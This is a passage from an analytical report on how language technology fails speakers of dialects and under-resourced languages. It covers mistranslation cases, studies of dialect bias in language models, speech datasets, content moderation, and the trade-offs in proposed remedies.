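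The evidence that would settle the dispute is missing. In 2018 the government did not know how many conflicting results had led to rejections. A German university evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the findings were still unpublished in June 2026. No court cases about the software were pending then, perhaps because applicants can't tell how much it affected the decisions on their applications.

### Mistranslated posts and profiles

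People who act on a machine translation don't always catch its errors. In October 2017 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself leaning on a bulldozer, with a colloquial Arabic greeting meaning "good morning". Facebook translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police questioned him for several hours before they recognised the mistake and let him go.

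The translation was Facebook's mistake, but the police chose to act on it without asking anyone who knew Arabic. The bulldozer probably made the mistranslation more believable, since attackers had used such vehicles before. Facebook apologised for the translation.

In October 2023 the technology publication *404 Media* reported that Instagram's English translation of some users' profiles had added a statement that Palestinian "terrorists" were fighting for their freedom. The profiles contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah* ("praise be to God"). Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem, but it did not explain the cause.

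Scarce dialect data probably doesn't explain the Instagram error, because *alhamdulillah* is among the most common phrases in both dialectal Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). More likely, the translation model had learned to associate Palestinians with terrorism from its training text. The harm was mainly representational, and there were no reports of arrests, but the 2017 case shows that such a mistranslation can lead to one.

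### Machine translation in asylum files

Asylum authorities often judge credibility by comparing what an applicant said on different occasions. A small translation error can therefore seriously harm the applicant's case by making consistent accounts look contradictory.

*Rest of World*, a publication that covers technology outside the West, reported in 2023 that a US judge had rejected a Pashto-speaking Afghan woman's claim because her written statement did not seem to match her interviews. In the interviews, she had said that she went through a particular event alone, but the statement appeared to say that others were with her. A translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement.

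The *Guardian* reported another case that year, in which a woman sought asylum in the United States because her father had abused her. She called him *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but is also slang for "my father" in some varieties of Spanish. A translation tool translated the phrase literally, and the authorities rejected her claim. Translation tools can fail on regional expressions even in Spanish, which has far more data than Pashto.

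Both accounts came through Respond Crisis Translation, an organisation of human translators, which has an interest in showing that machines make mistakes. That doesn't make the cases false, but nobody knows how many asylum files contain such errors. Human interpreters make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would need error rates for both. This comparison is becoming more pressing in Germany, where members of parliament have urged the interior ministry to use cheaper digital tools for its mass translation needs, according to Bundesregierung (2026).

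### Simulated jobs and verdicts

Dialect might also affect a decision even when the software interprets every word correctly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by how they write. They adapted the *matched-guise* method from linguistics, in which listeners rate recordings of one person speaking two languages or dialects, without knowing that the speaker is the same.

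The researchers used about 2,000 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a version in standard American English that had the same meaning. They put one version into a prompt about the person who had written it, without mentioning race, and measured how probable the model found different jobs. Their measure of association was

association = average of log [p(job | AAE text) / p(job | standard text)]

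If a model gives "cook" a probability of 0.02 after the AAE text and 0.01 after the standard text, the logarithm of the ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the job more with AAE. The models associated AAE with less prestigious jobs.

The researchers also set up hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Across the models, they convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases with AAE texts and 62.1% with standard ones. In a second experiment the defendant had committed murder, and the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% with standard ones.

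When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave fairly positive answers. Training with human feedback made their open statements about race more favourable without removing the bias against AAE. A company that tested its model only by asking about racial groups would miss this bias.

#### German dialects

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of ten models. GPT-4o translated 350 Wikipedia texts from seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German, into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Each model then saw both versions of a text, presented as the work of two writers. It wrote a short profile of each writer and recommended, for example, which one should apply to be a farmworker and which a psychiatrist.

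A decision that fitted the stereotype scored 1, and one that went against it scored −1. An average of 0 means no consistent bias, and 0.5 means that 75 of 100 decisions fitted the stereotype. All ten models showed bias in these decisions. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, consistently gave dialect writers the jobs that require less education.

The models had to send one writer to each job, so they couldn't answer that the texts gave no reason to distinguish between them. Forcing this choice is a good way to detect a preference, but it may exaggerate how much the preference would matter to an employer who assesses applicants one at a time. Some of the other decisions are less clearly harmful. Recommending a house in the country to a dialect writer is a stereotype but may be a reasonable guess, because more dialect speakers live in rural areas.

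The models showed more bias when told that a writer used a dialect than when shown dialect text. Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite for race. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to avoid open racial stereotypes but have paid less attention to regional ones. People are also prejudiced against German dialects. Bui and colleagues cite research showing that dialect speakers earn less and are at a disadvantage in hiring.

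#### Newer models and Arabic

The newest model in Hofmann and colleagues' study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Bui and colleagues found the effect in GPT-5 Mini, and in Törnberg's study GPT-5 was among the LLMs that labelled AAE messages as angry more often. The bias therefore persisted at least into the models of 2025. Neither later study repeated the trials, so the gap in verdicts may have shrunk, grown or disappeared since.

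Eida and colleagues note that Egyptians tend to see speakers of prestigious Arabic dialects as more competent and credible, which affects how schools and employers treat people. They did not ask the models to judge the speakers, but their paired Cairene and Sa'idi sentences would make that experiment fairly easy.

### Documented and hypothetical decisions

| Case | Consequence for a real person | Known error rate or size of bias |
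|---|---|---|
| Facebook's mistranslated greeting | Arrest and several hours of questioning | No |
| Machine-translated asylum statements | Rejected claims | No |
| DIAS | Conflicting result in the file, with an unknown effect on the decision | Yes, on BAMF's own test recordings |
| Experiments by Hofmann and colleagues and Bui and colleagues | None | Yes, under artificial conditions |

The documented cases prove that language errors can lead to people losing their liberty or protection, but journalists heard about them because something went badly wrong, so the cases don't show how often such errors happen. The experiments measure a bias precisely, but they didn't affect any real defendants or job applicants. No court would convict someone because of a single tweet, and in a real trial other evidence might outweigh or hide the effect of dialect.

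The hiring experiments come closest to real use, because some employers already use LLMs to screen applicants. But few people write job applications in Bavarian or AAE, so the effect is more likely to matter when software assesses a recorded interview or a candidate's social media posts. Researchers could test this by submitting matched applications to employers' screening tools, as economists have long done with human recruiters.

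BAMF may already hold much of the necessary evidence on DIAS. Some applicants submit a passport after the software has analysed their speech. Comparing their results with their passports would show how often the results contradict honest applicants from each country. Comparing the results with the final decisions would show whether honest applicants whose results contradicted them were more likely to be rejected.

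## Proposed remedies and the objections to them

The main proposals for closing dialect gaps are to collect dialect data, employ native speakers on better terms, publish error rates by dialect and let communities control their own data. Researchers have tested collecting dialect data far more than the other proposals, almost always on benchmarks.

### Collecting dialect data

The newest data projects mostly record speech, because people speak dialects more than they write them. Developers use the recordings to train *speech recognition*, software that turns speech into text, and measure the results by *word error rate*:

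word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words that nobody said.

*Saudi dataset cuts AI errors in Arabic dialects* (Arab News, October 2026) reported that the chip company NVIDIA had nearly halved its speech model's errors on Saudi dialects. The story was based on a technical post on NVIDIA's own blog. NVIDIA trained the model on 133.7 hours of Najdi and Hijazi speech from SADA, a dataset launched by the Saudi government's data and AI authority. *Arabic ASR on the SADA Large-Scale Arabic Speech Corpus with Transformer-Based Models* (Gerazov, Politi and Bratières, 2025) describes the full dataset as 668 hours of audio from Saudi television shows. Training took four and a half hours on two processors, so the recordings and transcripts probably cost more than the training.

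In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 19 African languages. Google and its African partners had asked roughly 5,000 people to describe pictures in their own words, and the team trained three existing models on the transcribed recordings.

| Model | Speech tested | Word error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 | Najdi and Hijazi | about 55% | about 30% |
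| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 | All dialects in SADA | 58.8% | 35.6% |
| Google Gemma 3n | 19 African languages | 98.1% | 43.4% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 19 African languages | 122.5% | 51.2% |
| Meta MMS | 17 languages before, 19 after | 51.2% | 42.3% |

The table understates the improvement in MMS, because the "after" figure includes two languages that the original model did not support. On the 17 languages that both versions covered, the error rate fell to about 40%.

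These gains are large, but the systems still make many mistakes. If errors were independent, a system with a 30% word error rate would get only about 3% of ten-word sentences entirely right. Some errors are harmless, since an acceptable alternative spelling counts as a wrong word. On SADA, NVIDIA's model got 12.2% of characters wrong after training, which suggests that many of the wrong words were nearly right. Even two human transcribers in the African project differed on 4.8% of characters.

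Results also depend on the kind of speech. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), which covers nine African languages, reports a word error rate of only 3.24% for Swahili, but it was measured on recordings of people reading sentences aloud. A farmer describing a sick cow over a bad phone line would be much harder to transcribe. The models trained by Diack and colleagues did transfer to three collections recorded by other teams, so what they had learned was not specific to one dataset.

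Dialect speech can also help earlier in training. *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition* (Djanibekov, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with dialect speech in its general training had better coverage and performance than earlier models. For text, recent general models often do better than Arabic-specialised ones, so a label such as "Arabic model" is a poor guide to performance.

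#### What it costs and whose dialect it records

*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed prices for about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages. Speakers received about $16 for each hour of accepted audio, and transcribers about $38 an hour. If the transcription rate is also per hour of audio, recording everything and transcribing all the unscripted speech would cost roughly $137,000, plus the cost of reviewers, travel and a custom phone app. If it is per hour of work, the total would be several times higher, because transcribing an hour of speech takes much longer than an hour.

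The main objection is that such projects can recreate the dialect gap on a smaller scale. Wanzare and colleagues gave priority to dialects common in formal media so that more people would understand them. All their Somali recordings are in Maxatiri, the basis of the standard written language. About 64% of contributors had some tertiary education, only about 5% were known to be over 40, and the project's app failed on many older, cheaper phones. Software trained on these recordings may work worst for the people with the fewest alternatives. The team did set quotas for age and sex and noted each speaker's dialect, so other researchers can at least measure the problem.

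### Native annotators and reviewers

More recordings won't help if labellers misunderstand the posts they label. Research projects often hire native speakers at reasonable rates. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech that mixes languages, paid its transcribers $10 to $50 an hour. The Arabic moderators in the Maghreb study earned $400 to $600 a month, or about $2.50 to $3.75 an hour for a 160-hour month. The comparison is rough because the transcribers worked flexible hours in other countries, but they earned more even though they saw no disturbing material.

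Elswah and colleagues found that contractors advertised moderation jobs as "customer service" or "data annotation", and that recruits learned what the work was only when training began. Training usually lasted two weeks, relied on examples such as American celebrities' pages and left out the graphic content moderators would later have to watch. Some moderators who needed time to recover from that content had to take it from their one-hour daily break. Secrecy rules made it hard for them to discuss the job even with their families.

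Proposed remedies include giving moderators better pay and psychological support, longer training, and direct contact with the people who write the rules, and judging them by accuracy more than speed. Elswah (2024), in *How to Moderate Cleavage on Social Media?*, adds that training should use regional examples.

Giving moderators more time would be fairly cheap. A moderator who earns $500 a month and reviews 700 items a day is paid about 3 cents an item, so doubling the time for each decision would add about 3 cents. Elswah and colleagues cite a figure of about 3 million posts a day for Facebook's outsourced moderators. At Maghrebi wages, doubling the time spent on all of them would cost about $36 million a year. Meta could afford this, even with the added cost of offices, supervision and higher wages elsewhere.

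A more serious objection is that native speakers disagree too, as the Moroccan annotators of Bazaid and Zubiaga's sexism dataset did. Knowing a dialect prevents misreadings but doesn't settle what a rule should mean. A group of native speakers can also be unrepresentative. The transcribers for *AfriSwitch* were all college-educated and aged 18 to 35, which may have affected how they wrote down informal speech.

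### Error rates by dialect

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, comes close to requiring the reporting that researchers want. All but small companies must publish a yearly report on their moderation, including indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language.

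EU law requires platforms to publish error rates only for the EU's official languages. Maltese is an official language with about half a million speakers, and it descends from a medieval form of Arabic related to today's Tunisian. Millions of people in Europe speak Arabic, but it isn't an official language, so platforms don't have to publish error rates for the Arabic spoken by Moroccans in France. The law doesn't require separate figures for dialects of official languages either, so a single German figure can cover both standard German and Bavarian.

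The law also gives companies much freedom to choose an indicator. They could use the share of removals that users get reversed on appeal. In Magdy and colleagues' collection of deleted Facebook posts, this would give an error rate of 3.6%, although most annotators saw no violation in over half of the posts. This measure also excludes harmful posts that a platform leaves up.

A better measure would use random samples of posts in each dialect, labelled by native speakers. To estimate a false positive rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, a company would need about 1,800 harmless posts. Three annotators spending a minute on each would take 90 hours, or $4,500 at $50 an hour. Estimating how much hate speech the system misses costs more because hate speech is rare. If it made up 0.7% of posts, annotators would have to read about 29,000 to find 200 examples, at a cost of roughly $70,000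 per dialect, which a large platform could still afford.

Companies could reasonably object that people will misread the results, though publishing both error rates would make this less likely. Another concern is that detailed figures might help people evade the filters, but an error rate for a whole dialect reveals much less than a list of banned phrases would.

The Act also lets approved researchers use platforms' internal data to study serious risks in the EU. They might use the data to measure errors on Arabic posts in Europe, but the Act gives no comparable right to someone studying users in Rabat.

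### Te Hiku Media and community control

Most open datasets let anyone reuse people's speech. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, did not allow this for the recordings it collected. In 2018 it held a ten-day competition in which people read Māori sentences aloud. Karen Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, 310 hours in total. By 2024 Te Hiku's software transcribed Māori with 92% accuracy, according to NVIDIA, whose tools Te Hiku used. Māori has few sounds and a regular spelling, so the same number of hours might produce less accurate transcription in an Arabic dialect.

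Te Hiku shares the recordings only under its own licence, based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Hao reports that users must respect Māori values, use the recordings only in ways the speakers have agreed to, and pass any benefits back to Māori people. Te Hiku can therefore refuse a company that wants to build a product and sell it back to the community.

A licence can't protect speech that is already online. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on web audio that included more than 1,300 hours labelled as Māori, and members of Te Hiku criticised this as a form of colonisation. Restrictions can also exclude people who would use the data well. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye et al., 2025) notes that researchers in poorer countries often struggle to obtain restricted datasets. It releases 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages under an open licence,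 with guidance on responsible use. By contrast, a South African dataset under the community-oriented Esethu licence has nine hours from eight speakers, though the licence isn't necessarily the reason it is small.

Diack and colleagues describe a compromise in which the African universities and companies that collected the recordings own them but make them openly available. This builds local expertise and gives these institutions credit, but leaves them little say over how others use the data.

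Community control suits communities that have an institution they trust to represent them. Nobody could plausibly speak for everyone who uses Egyptian Arabic, for example, and in many countries the obvious representative would be the government, which some speakers have good reason to fear.

### Measured effects on users

The data projects have measured effects only on benchmarks. No one has published results on how community licences or better conditions for moderators affect users, and Meta has not released error rates for its dialect routing.

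The best evidence of a change for users comes from Meta's decision to relax its ban on the word "shaheed." Widely viewed posts containing the word then became more common, though perhaps partly because of the news. Facebook's automatic detection of hate speech improved around the time it hired Burmese-speaking reviewers, but its figures don't measure how much of it users still saw.

A platform could run a much better test by sending a random half of flagged posts to speakers of the right dialect and handling the rest as before. Native speakers could then check both sets of decisions without knowing who had made them.

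### Should speakers use the standard language instead?

One objection is that most work on Arabic dialects is unnecessary because Arabic speakers already share a written language, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). One good MSA system can serve 22 countries, whereas developers have to repeat at least part of the work for every dialect. Schools teach MSA, and many Arabs value it as a common bond and for its closeness to the language of the Quran. The objection is probably right for contracts and official letters.

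Not everyone has had enough schooling to use Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Morocco's 2024 census classed about a quarter of people aged ten and over as illiterate. Occhini and colleagues cite a UNESCO figure that 40% of the world's population lacks access to education in a language they speak or understand. Someone who can't read needs a system that understands speech, and hardly anyone speaks MSA at home.

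Switching to a standard variety has drawbacks even for people who can do it. Modern Standard Arabic sounds out of place in casual conversation, and a filter that works only on standard English adds to the pressure that speakers of African American English already face to change how they speak.

The strongest reply to the sceptic is content moderation, where the person who needs protection doesn't choose the language of the abuse. Even if a Tunisian woman reports harassment in Modern Standard Arabic, the insults will still be in Tunisian Arabic.

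### Does better coverage strengthen surveillance?

Software that understands a dialect can help the police as easily as it can help patients. Searching automatic transcripts of thousands of phone calls takes far fewer people than listening to the calls. *The Thiomi Dataset* warns that speech recognition could be used to monitor minority languages. Some Quechua speakers already rely on poor coverage of their language to avoid having posts removed.

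Legal terms offer limited protection. Wanzare and colleagues prohibit the use of their recordings for surveillance, discrimination or exploitation, but release them under a standard open licence that permits almost any use with credit. It is unclear whether the ban would bind anyone, and a security service that violated it would be unlikely to disclose this.

One reply is that governments use language software even when it is bad. A better translation would have spared the Palestinian worker whom Israeli police arrested over a mistranslated greeting. This argument is good where the danger is a false accusation, but it fails where the authorities want to find real dissent, because accurate software would help them. Whether better coverage protects people therefore depends largely on who can use it and whether courts can restrain them.

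Steven Bird, a linguist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, objects in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020) that technologists often treat Indigenous languages as data to be extracted, and assume that speakers want the same tools as everyone else. Projects built this way can bypass the people who have authority over local knowledge. A community may care more about elders teaching children on their own land than about a speech recogniser. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), Bird adds that people in such communities often already use a larger language with outsiders, so they may not need the local one translated.

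Bird's argument is convincing for small multilingual communities, but it applies much less to Moroccan Arabic, which has tens of millions of speakers and whose content platforms already moderate. Te Hiku also shows that an Indigenous community may want the technology as long as the community controls it. Within a community, younger speakers may want a keyboard or captions that their elders consider unimportant. Developers should ask a community before collecting data, and accept a refusal.

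### Few languages or many?

Funders have both concentrated money on a few widely spoken languages and spread it across many. The African Next Voices project aims to collect tens of thousands of hours of speech for up to 20 of Africa's most spoken languages, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a Meta speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. A fund for Mozilla's Common Voice, a project in which volunteers donate recordings, helped over 170 new language communities join.

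The argument for concentrating on a few languages is that it reaches more people and is more likely to produce usable tools. With a budget for 3,000 hours, a funder could record 600 hours in each of five languages or 50 hours in each of 60. The second choice could end in representation washing, where 60 languages are listed as covered but few have tools that work. Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, still had a word error rate of 76% after Diack and colleagues trained a model on it.

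The best reply is that the first hours of data usually help more than later ones. NVIDIA nearly halved its model's errors on Saudi dialects with only 133.7 hours of data, although it had already trained the model on other Arabic. Occhini and colleagues similarly argue that English has so many models that another adds little, while the same effort could give an unserved language its first model. Speakers of small languages can also argue that a policy of helping the largest groups first may never reach them.

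In practice, projects rarely choose only one or the other. Wanzare and colleagues chose languages partly by number of speakers and partly to represent Kenya's main language families. They recorded about 93 hours per million speakers of Kikuyu and 240 per million speakers of Maasai. Blasi and colleagues' formula would express this compromise as a value of τ between 0 and 1.

Speaker numbers also don't show whether people can easily use another well-supported language. Occhini and colleagues call for funding based on need, but their index measures readiness, which includes internet access and education. A funder that chose the highest scores could pass over the people with the fewest options. Funders would do better to start with large groups who can't easily use another well-supported language, and keep funding each one until the tools work for everyday tasks. A smaller open fund, like the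 one for Common Voice, could support any community that asks for help, which would also avoid imposing technology on those that don't want it.
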